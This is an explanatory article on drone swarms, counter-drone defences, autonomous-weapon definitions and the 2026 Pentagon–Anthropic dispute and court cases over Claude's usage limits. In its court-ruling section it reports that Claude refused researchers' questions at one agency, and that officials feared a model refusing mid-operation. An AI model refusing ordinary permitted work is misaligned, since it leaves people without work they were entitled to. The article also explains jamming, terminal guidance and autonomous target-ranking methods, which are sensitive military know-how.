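# Defence against drone swarms and the argument that countering AI requires AI

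## What are drone swarms and autonomous defences?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate through software. An autonomous defence is a combination of sensors, software and weapons that can identify incoming aircraft and fire on them without a person approving each shot. Because drones are cheap, states and armed groups can now buy precise flying weapons in large quantities. Some military officials argue that human crews will not keep up with attacks on that scale, and that the defence must therefore choose its targets and fire by itself.

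Even small drone attacks can cause harm. On 17 October 2023, Iran-backed militias sent two one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on their targets, against al-Asad, an air base in western Iraq hosting American troops. The defenders shot one down. The other, though damaged, got through and injured several soldiers. Air defenders call a drone that gets through a leaker. In *Countering the Swarm*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) expect such attacks to grow larger and more complex as attackers get better at planning them.

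### Swarms, mass attacks and saturation attacks

Newspapers use "swarm" for almost any large number of drones in the air. The term covers at least three different things, which pose different problems for a defender.

The simplest kind of drone swarm is a group of drones that each have their own pilot. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which small quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia, was close to this. Operators chose the targets on their screens, although according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the drones also carried software that could adjust their flight if the radio link failed. Piloted drones normally need that link, so defenders can attack it. Pettyjohn and Campbell count electronic attack, such as jamming the control signal, among the most effective ways to stop commercial drones.

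A second kind of attack has no pilots. The crew loads a route into each drone before launch, and the drone flies it. The Shahed, a one-way attack drone of Iranian design, usually works this way. A receiver that detects control signals cannot detect it, because there are none, though jamming its satellite navigation may still push it off course. The drones also do not respond to each other, so if the defenders shoot down half of them, the other half continue on their routes. Both this and the crowd of piloted drones are mass attacks, meaning many drones launched together without coordination between them.

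Drones in a swarm take account of each other. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, explain the difference with an imaginary battle between two fleets of 500 drones. One operator directs all the Blue drones through formations scripted in advance, and each drone attacks the nearest enemy. The Red drones share a single picture of the battle over short-range radio links, assign one drone to each target, and revise the plan together when something changes, even if jamming has cut them off from their headquarters. By Bates and Quick's definition, only Red is a swarm. Light shows don't qualify, and neither do groups that follow a leader drone, since the group falls apart if the leader or the operator is lost.

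That is a demanding definition, and Bates has a commercial interest in it because she runs a company that licenses the kind of coordination software she says is missing. But Pettyjohn also emphasises coordination, telling The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that the drones in a swarm would be "coordinating their behavior, without any human involved". A defender can usually use a looser test that allows for a leader drone. If shooting down one drone changes what the others do, the attack is a swarm, and the defender cannot count on the rest of it unfolding as it began.

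A saturation attack uses more weapons than the defence can engage in the time it has, whether or not the weapons coordinate. Suppose a gun needs ten seconds for each target and the drones are within its range for a minute. The gun can engage six drones, so seven would saturate it, and more ammunition would not help. A laser has no ammunition to run out of, as Pettyjohn and Campbell point out, but it can engage only one drone at a time and must hold its beam on each until the drone fails. Whether an attack saturates a defence therefore depends on the defence as much as on the attack, and a small swarm may not be a saturation attack at all.

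### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one decision to act against one target, together with the act itself. Soldiers use the term kill chain for the steps that lead to an engagement and the check on its result afterwards. A counter-drone system (C-UAS in military texts) is the equipment that carries out these steps. The steps are easiest to follow with a single drone, such as a Shahed approaching a base at night.

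The defenders must first detect the drone, which is often the hardest part. Most air-defence radars are designed for fast jets at high altitude, and a small, slow, low-flying object may show up late or be lost among false echoes. Ukraine therefore also listens for Shahed drones with a network of microphones on mobile-phone towers. Sound gives only a rough location, so the defenders then track the drone with a more precise sensor, such as a radar or a camera with a laser rangefinder, which measures its position repeatedly until they know its course and speed well enough to aim.

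The defenders must then identify whether the object is hostile and what model it is. The crew or the software can compare its speed, height and heading with those of known drones, and a camera can show its shape unless fog or cloud blocks the view. Identification becomes much harder when both armies fly the same commercial models, as they do in Ukraine.

The defenders then decide whether to fire, and with what. After engaging the drone, they assess the result. If it is still flying, they must decide whether to try again, with the drone now closer. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, defenders usually have a matter of minutes to make all these decisions. With fifty drones, the crew is at a different step with each of them at once, so proposals for automation rarely cover only the firing. Software can detect or identify drones while a person still decides whether to fire. It can also make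 that decision, and the dispute about autonomous defence is mostly about that step.

Whatever stops the drone is the effector. The main kinds are:

- guns, which fire large amounts of cheap ammunition over a short distance;
- rockets, which carry their own motor and reach further than bullets;
- guided missiles, which have the longest reach and carry sensors to find the target;
- interceptor drones, which can wait in the air and ram the attacker;
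- jammers and spoofers, which block the drone's control or navigation signals or feed it a false position;
- high-energy lasers, which burn the drone or blind its camera;
- high-power microwave weapons, which disable the electronics of many nearby drones at once.

Nets, shelters and decoys do not stop a drone in the air, but they limit what it can do if it arrives.

### In, on and out of the loop

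Writers on military automation describe the human role in terms of a "loop" of decisions. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot engage a target until that person approves. The Altius, an attack drone made by the American company Anduril, can find a possible target by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort.

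A person is "on the loop" if the weapon can fire without their approval while they watch and can stop it. Warships have worked this way for decades. When too many missiles are approaching for the crew to handle one by one, an operator can switch the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, to automatic fire. The gun then picks its targets and shoots at them while the crew supervises.

"Out of the loop" means that nobody can step in. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, gave Schneider an old example in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead fires a missile that homes in on radars. The missile flies a certain distance, switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. If the radar turns out to be on a hospital roof, no one can call the missile back.

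Officials do not always use these phrases so strictly. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and the new text describes "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. A sailor who switches a gun to automatic fire has initiated an action, but on the stricter usage is only on the loop, because the gun fires at each missile without the sailor's approval. So when a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", that could mean a person approves each engagement or only starts the system. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the policy's 2023 revision, reports that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear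 in the policy.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version had "human operator", but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make little difference. A weapon is still autonomous if its operator can step in and end an engagement. The directive calls this type operator-supervised, which is roughly what others mean by a human on the loop.

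A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it may find, track and rank candidates, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, observes that the categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Artificial intelligence is not part of the definition.

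Under the directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is such a group, but a model of aircraft is not. An officer who approves an attack on "those forty drones coming from the north" may therefore have selected the targets, and the system that shoots them down could count as semi-autonomous even if it determines the order. It could not if the officer's order were to shoot anything that resembles a Shahed. It is unclear how far this reading extends. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the directive does not settle whether the approval still covers each of them. The same doubt would arise if a drone raid split up after an officer approved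 shooting it down.

These definitions are American, and governments have not agreed on international ones. The American definitions may also change, because a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

People outside the Pentagon tend to speak of "fully autonomous weapons". The phrase was central to a dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model Claude. Horowitz told Schneider that he objected to the company's wording, "because nobody knows what they mean", but not to its position, which he took to be that language models are not ready to run such weapons.

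Whether a radar-homing missile counts as autonomous depends on the definition. If "fully autonomous" means that no one has any control after launch, the missile qualifies. But the Pentagon classes such fire-and-forget weapons as semi-autonomous, provided that the operator selected the target beforehand and the crew follows procedures meant to keep other objects out of the seeker's view. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that searches for radars and destroys them, does much the same thing in its last moments, yet Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The difference is whether a person chose that particular radar before launch, which nobody could tell from watching the weapon.

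The disagreement over the Altius is about whether to classify it by what it can do or by how it is used. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, so some might call it fully autonomous on the basis of that capacity. Anduril has advertised it as having an operator on the loop. If crews use it as the chief executive described, with a person making the final decision, it is semi-autonomous. All three descriptions can be accurate, and switching from one mode to another may require a change of settings or orders rather than new hardware.

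### Fixed rules and machine learning

A weapon can fire automatically without anything that most people would now call AI. A radar repeatedly measures an object's position, and a computer joins the measurements into a track. The computer fires if the object meets conditions that programmers have set. For example, the conditions might be that the object is within two kilometres, is closing on the ship at more than 200 metres a second, and has not identified itself as friendly. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact sheet on the Phalanx, dates the system's first installation to 1980 and lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among the things it does by itself. Horowitz estimates that about 40 militaries have fielded automatic weapons of this general sort since the early 1980s.

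In machine learning, engineers show a program many labelled images and adjust it until it sorts them correctly, instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. The program then sorts images it has never seen. Horowitz describes a weapon that flies to an area and uses such a program to check each object until it identifies a Russian tank. Training on examples lets a machine recognise things that no one could capture in a few rules about speed and distance. It also makes mistakes harder to foresee, because the engineers cannot tell from the program what it will do with an unfamiliar image.

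Machine learning appeals to defenders mainly because it can help identify objects. A ship's defences can recognise an incoming missile by its speed. But a small drone may fly no faster than a bird or a light aircraft, so a system that relies on speed will either miss it or fire at too many other things. Some newer counter-drone systems therefore use trained software to compare data from several sensors and identify the object. Pettyjohn and Campbell want the Pentagon to invest in this, and in AI for command and control, to speed up the whole sequence.

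The claim that AI attacks call for AI defences can mean two different things. If "AI" includes fixed rules, which Horowitz calls "good old-fashioned AI", the claim is that we need more of the rule-based defences ships have had since 1980, used against a wider range of targets. If "AI" means machine learning, the need for speed is not enough to support the claim, since fixed rules are fast too. One would also have to show that rules cannot tell the targets apart or cannot assign them well to the available weapons. It is also unclear what counts as an AI attack. A mass attack by drones on pre-set routes needs no machine learning, and Bates and Quick maintain that even a true swarm depends first on software that keeps the drones agreed on a shared picture, which making each drone more intelligent cannot replace.

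## What is the argument that AI attacks need AI defences, and who makes it?

Officials who want air defences to fire without waiting for a person tend to describe a frightening attack and leave the reasoning to the listener. Written out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Attacks will come in large numbers, at high speed and without radio links that a defender could jam.
2. People who must approve each engagement separately cannot keep up with such attacks.
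3. Machines can keep up, and their mistakes will be rare enough to tolerate.
4. No other remedy, such as more crews, earlier warning or stronger shelters, is enough.

So commanders must be free to let their defences engage without per-target approval, that is, without a person approving every engagement separately.

Step 1 combines numbers, speed and the lack of a radio link, which don't always occur together. Shahed-type drones can attack in large numbers and usually have no radio link, but they are slow. Hypersonic missiles are very fast, but an enemy will have far fewer of them. Numbers and speed leave the crew less time to respond, while the lack of a link means there is no pilot's signal to jam.

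Step 2 concerns only per-target approval. An officer might instead give raid-level approval, a single approval for all the targets in an incoming attack, which need not take longer for forty drones than for four. The argument therefore allows a good deal of human control. The officer can decide when to switch the defence on, which part of the sky it covers and what kinds of object it may fire at, then watch it and switch it off, as ships' crews do with the Phalanx gun.

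The claim in step 3 that mistakes are "rare enough to tolerate" can be true in one place and false in another, even with the same software, because the harm a mistake does depends on where the weapon is. Suppose a gun mistakes one harmless object in ten thousand for a drone. On a ship far out at sea, the mistake would probably just waste ammunition, but beside an airport the gun might shoot down an airliner.

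Step 4 is the hardest to establish because no story about an attack can prove it. It requires comparing autonomous fire with everything else the defender could buy, and defining "enough". If "enough" means that no drone ever gets through, autonomous fire is unlikely to be enough either.

### From defensive fire to autonomous weapons in general

If all four steps are true, they show that a base under attack should be able to shoot down drones without asking an officer about each one. People often use the same steps to argue for removing limits on autonomous weapons in general, whether in a supplier's contract, a military policy or a treaty. That doesn't follow, because the steps don't apply to a drone that an army sends over enemy lines to look for soldiers. The army chooses when to make that attack, so it is not under the same time pressure.

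Such a drone may also need autonomy because of jamming, but that is a separate argument. Jamming so often cuts Ukrainian pilots off from their drones that some of the drones can now fly the last kilometre on their own. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told Schneider that this was an absolute necessity where jamming is heavy. The third step of this argument would be about misidentifying people and vehicles, not drones.

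The case for defensive fire needs at least two more premises to support the stronger conclusion. The first is that software good enough to tell a drone from a bird is also good enough to tell a soldier from a farmer, which nothing in the defensive case supports. The second is more serious, and the Pentagon relied on it in 2026. It holds that nobody can write a rule that exempts defensive uses and keeps the limits on other uses. Some people add that rivals will build such weapons anyway, so limits only hold back the side that keeps them. That may be true, but then the conclusion depends on the rivalry, and the drone swarm is only an example.

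A middle position is that limits on autonomous weapons are acceptable, but that only the law and the armed forces, not suppliers, may set them.

### What Murray and Gainey said

Gen. John Murray led Army Futures Command, which is responsible for modernising the US Army. Osborn's *Autonomous Weapons May Fire Without Humans .. But Only on Defense* reports that he told a webinar in January 2021 that a human might have to make "that first decision" against a drone swarm, but that he was "just not sure that any human can keep up" after it. His second remark expresses step 2 of the argument as a doubt. His comments are also compatible with raid-level approval, since the first decision could cover the whole attack.

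Murray then asked how much human involvement "non-lethal decisions" need. Shooting down a drone would count as non-lethal because nobody is aboard, but only if the target really is a drone. If a crew fires at a helicopter by mistake, the decision is lethal. Osborn cites Firestorm, a program the Army had tried out in an exercise the previous autumn, as an example of software's speed. It matched sensor data to the best available weapon almost at once. A person could still give the order to fire after such a program has made its match.

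Lt. Gen. Sean Gainey, who heads the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, spoke more firmly at a symposium in Alabama in August 2025. He wanted a system that can identify the threat and "auto-select the right interceptor", and he promised to "push the boundaries on that, because we have to". Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* presents this as taking the human out of the decision. Gainey's quoted words don't quite support that, because a system can choose the interceptor and still wait for someone to approve the launch.

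Gainey's reason was mostly a forecast. American forces could handle the attacks of 2025, although they increasingly used expensive missiles, but he expected that swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm them. He also thought that countries such as Russia were making drones more autonomous to evade American defences. But he added, in Defense One's paraphrase, that bringing more sensors, intelligence and people to the mission was more important than autonomy. This complicates step 4, because if a new line of sensors detects a raid ten minutes earlier, the crew gets back some of the time it lacked. Gainey may well think that the defence needs both, but how much autonomy it needs would then depend on how much the other measures achieve.

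Neither general, in these remarks, asked for an end to limits on autonomous weapons in general.

### Emil Michael's scenarios

The fullest public test of the argument was the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over Claude, Anthropic's large language model (a program trained on enormous amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had always excluded "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

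Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the talks for the Pentagon. After they failed, he gave his side on a podcast in March 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He described a scenario involving Golden Dome, a planned missile defence with weapons in orbit, in which the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said that a human operator might be unable to make out the target by eye, and that letting the machine respond would carry little risk because it would happen in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you".

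He also described a base of sleeping soldiers, guarded by a laser that shoots down drones by itself, and asked who could object to that. In the longer version he gave Pirate Wires, a swarm of hundreds of drones descends on the base at night, and no human could defend against it.

These cases support the narrow conclusion well, for the reasons Michael gives. There are no bystanders in space, and the target is a weapon on its way to kill people. Neither is true of a machine that hunts for fighters in a town. The base is a less clear case than it sounds. Even if most of the soldiers are asleep, an officer could be on watch and give one approval for the whole raid. A laser also has to burn its targets one at a time, so the base might fall to hundreds of drones even if the software decided instantly.

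### The exceptions

Michael told the podcast that Anthropic offered an exception to its terms when he raised the missile scenario, and another when he raised the drone swarm. He rejected this approach, saying "exceptions doesn't work" because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years.

If that is accurate, the two sides already agreed about the cases that make autonomous defence look most necessary, but disagreed about whether anyone can identify those cases in advance. Michael has a point, since a list drawn up in 2026 will miss something, but a contract can also describe a category. An exception for defence against incoming uncrewed weapons would cover the missile and the swarm without naming either. Michael himself said that the military was working out different levels of autonomy according to risk. Those levels are also limits, though the Pentagon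 could change them without asking a company.

The two sides give different accounts of their exchange about a missile attack. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* places it in early December 2025. People close to the administration said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon to check with the company during the attack. People close to Anthropic said that it had offered an exception for missile defence. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and that the meeting took place in January.

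In a later sworn statement, Michael dated the meeting to 4 December and said that the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic "in real time" for an exception. If so, the arrangement was unworkable, because nobody can phone a supplier for permission in 90 seconds. However, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had asked for any say in operations beyond the usage terms. No one disputed that those terms were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude, and could not switch it off. An officer who skipped the call might have started a contract dispute, but no one at the company could have intervened during the attack.

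Emails between the two men became public at the end of June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, thinks they show a dispute over who decides how the military uses AI, rather than over access to Claude. Michael had made a similar point to an interviewer, saying that a company cannot sell AI to the Department of War and then not "let it do Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026).

Michael also worried about depending on one supplier. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael told the podcast that he had imagined the software refusing a task in the next such raid and leaving troops at risk, at a time when the military had no other model cleared for classified work. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma,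 2026) reports that he then sought out other laboratories and wanted all of them on the same terms. That is a sensible aim for a buyer, but it would apply equally to software that schedules fuel deliveries, so it does not depend on drones being too fast for people.

### Anthropic's objections, and whether Claude was the right tool

Anthropic disputed parts of Michael's account and said the protections it wanted were narrow and did not affect any existing use of Claude. It objected mainly to step 3. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and could not match the judgement of trained troops. In a television interview excerpted in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails*, he said AI models had a "basic unpredictability" that no one had yet solved.

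That objection is about present models, so it would no longer apply if they became reliable. Amodei also objected that if an army of drones can fight with no human soldiers deciding whom to shoot, someone has to work out who oversees it. Better models would make this concern more pressing. But it concerns weapons aimed at people, so it is a weak objection to a laser that shoots at drones over a base. Anthropic's willingness to make exceptions, if Michael reports it correctly, fits this reading.

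Horowitz thinks the quarrel was needless. Although he shared Anthropic's doubts about language models, he told Schneider that the Pentagon was not using them to run autonomous weapons and, as far as he knew, had not asked to. The military must test a weapon before fielding it, and it is hard to know how to test a language model for work where a mistake kills people. He doubted that a weapon run by a language model would pass the Pentagon's own review.

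He also argued that a model that exists only in the cloud cannot run an autonomous weapon, because the model needs a connection to distant data centres and the weapon generally has to work without one. This is convincing for a drone deep in enemy territory, but less so for a base, where a cable could connect the laser to a data centre. Even there, no commander would want the defence to depend on one cable.

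Heather Roff, the main author of the Pentagon's 2020 principles for ethical AI, also distinguished between the two kinds of software on WBUR. She said missile defence has long run on software with fixed rules, while language models are new to the Pentagon and have limits in high-stakes operations. Older software thus already does the kind of job in Michael's missile scenario, and the argument for autonomous defence is not a reason to put Claude in charge of it.

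The Pentagon's best reply is that it was negotiating about the future. Michael said of autonomous weapons that "someday it'll be real", and he wanted terms that would still suit the military then. If so, it hardly matters that nobody was asking for a weapon run by Claude in 2026. But that would mean Michael was asking Anthropic to give up a limit for uses that neither side could yet describe, and we can learn little about those uses from the 90-second missile.

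### The designation and the courts

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal decision followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, saying he thought they were "very close".

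Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It has won in one and lost in the other. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, ruled for the company in March, and again on 27 August when she decided the case. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. She also held that the law applies to adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that Anthropic was not one. Lin noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

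The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more receptive to the government from the start. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that when the court declined in the spring to suspend the designation, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks to be manipulation in this sense, whatever the company's motives.

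The majority also accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists as evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Lin had described what seems to be the same refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and said Anthropic had promptly worked to fix it. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law, too, requires malicious intent.

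Both courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier that limits how its product is used, so neither had to decide whether people are too slow to stop a drone swarm. The Pentagon's supporters see the supplier question as the important one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, grants that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. This supports the position that suppliers should not set the limits, but not the position that there should be no limits.

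The Pentagon may for now keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) was published. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

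## Are attacking drones autonomous today?

Step 1 of the argument is that attacks will be large and fast, and will not rely on radio links that a defender could jam. How autonomous the attacking drones are depends on which of four decisions software makes: what route to take, how to coordinate with other drones (if they do), what to target and when to strike. Software already makes each of these decisions in some drones, but no well-documented attack has left all four to software.

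### Pre-set routes

In a mass attack with Shahed-type drones, people decide nearly everything before launch. When a drone reaches the coordinates planners entered, it dives and explodes, even if the target has since moved away or a crowd has gathered there.

Such drones are dangerous even without advanced autonomy. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told a military conference in July 2025 that he knew of no NATO country able to defend its cities against 200 to 300 Shaheds a day, according to The Cipher Brief.

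Russian salvos of hundreds of drones seem to be less efficient than smaller ones, Robert Tollast writes in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He blames the lack of planning software that would let one team direct tens of long-range drones together. Such software could make mass attacks more effective even if the drones stayed as simple as they are now.

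### Why jamming leads to terminal guidance

A piloted drone's radio link carries the pilot's commands out and the camera picture back. A jammer disrupts the link by transmitting noise on the same frequency. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres away, the jammer's signal is 400 times stronger than the pilot's at the drone's receiver. Defenders tend to put jammers near whatever they are protecting, so the link is most likely to fail as the drone nears its target, when the pilot most needs it.

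One remedy is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it for kilometres, but as Michael Horowitz pointed out to Schneider, somebody can cut the cable. Another is terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last stretch without a link. In the simplest version, the pilot flies until the target is in view and marks it on the screen. The software then finds the same object in each new camera image and steers towards it, even if the link fails. The NZ Herald describes an early demonstration outside Kyiv in which a drone locked on to the chief executive of Vyriy, the company that made it, and followed him as he rode his motorcycle down a dirt path.

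Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, says that drones on both sides now sometimes use terminal guidance to complete the final seconds of an attack by themselves. A person has usually chosen the target by then, which makes the drone semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. But Horowitz says that some Ukrainian drones may also carry a library of targets they are allowed to hit. If the link fails before the pilot has marked a target, a drone with such a library could in principle find one for itself, so the same hardware can support different degrees of autonomy.

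A camera can also replace satellite navigation. Russia's V2U attack drone navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia adopted this method because Ukraine had disrupted satellite navigation so effectively, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

The main military attraction of autonomy is that a drone that navigates by camera and recognises its own target does not need to receive a signal, so a jammer has nothing to block. Autonomy does not protect the drone from guns, nets or microwave weapons, and cameras have their own weaknesses. Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes targeting software, reports in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) that heavy fog challenged its detection models.

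### Drones that choose their own target

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. People had programmed it to fly to that station. Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that its software then picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks, as Kramer reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, told Kramer it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

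The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, though most of it comes from Ukraine. The drones that investigators recovered in the city had no antennas and carried a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. A drone could use such a computer just to navigate, so the claim that the software chose the target depends on code that Ukrainian officials say they found on the unencrypted module. They say the code showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

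The drone also performed poorly. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says that it failed to get around a building beside the station. About five other drones flew with it, and none of them emitted radio signals, according to Proto Thema's *Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία*, a Greek account of the same investigation. Drones that transmit nothing cannot communicate with each other by radio, so this was probably a small mass attack and not a swarm. Radio silence defeats jammers but also makes it hard for drones to coordinate.

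An older Ukrainian case would go further, if it is true. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian maker of autonomous drones, says that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays the claim from New Scientist, describes a one-off test two years earlier. Kokhanovskyy has reasons to advertise the test, because he sells such drones and wants Ukraine to drop its rule against fully autonomous targeting in the final stage. An instruction to destroy everything also requires little judgement from the software, because whoever picks the area has the difficult task of telling soldiers from everyone else.

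The clearest account of such software comes from a Swedish demonstration in the winter of 2026, which the press reported in September. A drone from BAE Systems Bofors running Scaleout's software searched for targets, ranked them and dropped an explosive on the highest-ranked one, an armoured engineering vehicle. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. The drone needed no communications, though a pilot stood by to take over. Amir (2026) points out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that people had set the limits of the mission in advance, including a map of the area.

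Scaleout has explained the method in its account of what Tom's Hardware treats as a separate test. The program first looks for kinds of vehicle it has learned to recognise. It then works out how far away each one is from its size in the picture:

distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the picture

With a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a truck 3 metres high that appears 30 pixels high in the image is 100 metres away. A single estimate can be inaccurate, so the program averages many, giving more weight to those with higher confidence scores. Scaleout says this reduced the error to one or two metres.

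Next the program scores every vehicle and pursues the one with the highest score. If a more valuable vehicle comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval. If the target disappears behind cover, the drone flies to the target's last known position and searches again. The software selects which vehicle to attack, using criteria for value that people set beforehand.

All of this is the company's own description of a test on a Swedish range, where nobody was trying to destroy the drone. Tom's Hardware notes that the demonstrations came before any official NATO order or use in combat.

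### Drones that coordinate

Ukraine has also used small groups of coordinated drones in combat. To Vima's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025, quotes a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times. He typically flew three drones together and said that other units had flown up to eight. Swarmer had tested the software with 25 drones.

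In a typical attack on a trench, an operator gives a group of drones a zone to search. A reconnaissance drone maps a route for two others that carry small bombs. Once it finds an enemy position, the operator still has to approve the attack, but the drones then decide which of them releases its bombs and when. The mission takes three people instead of nine.

Coordination gets harder as the group grows. At one point Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. If every drone sends an update to every other, three drones exchange 6 messages in each round, eight exchange 56 and a hundred exchange 9,900. Designers can reduce the traffic, such as by having each drone update only its neighbours, and Tollast thinks better signal management has eased the problem. But the messages still have to get through while an enemy is jamming them.

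Some so-called swarming is simpler. In late 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry was expanding a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes that keep a group of drones from colliding. The drones fly there without satellite navigation, and the operator takes manual control of each in the final minutes. UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies* (2026) says that one battalion doubled its cargo deliveries in a month with the system.

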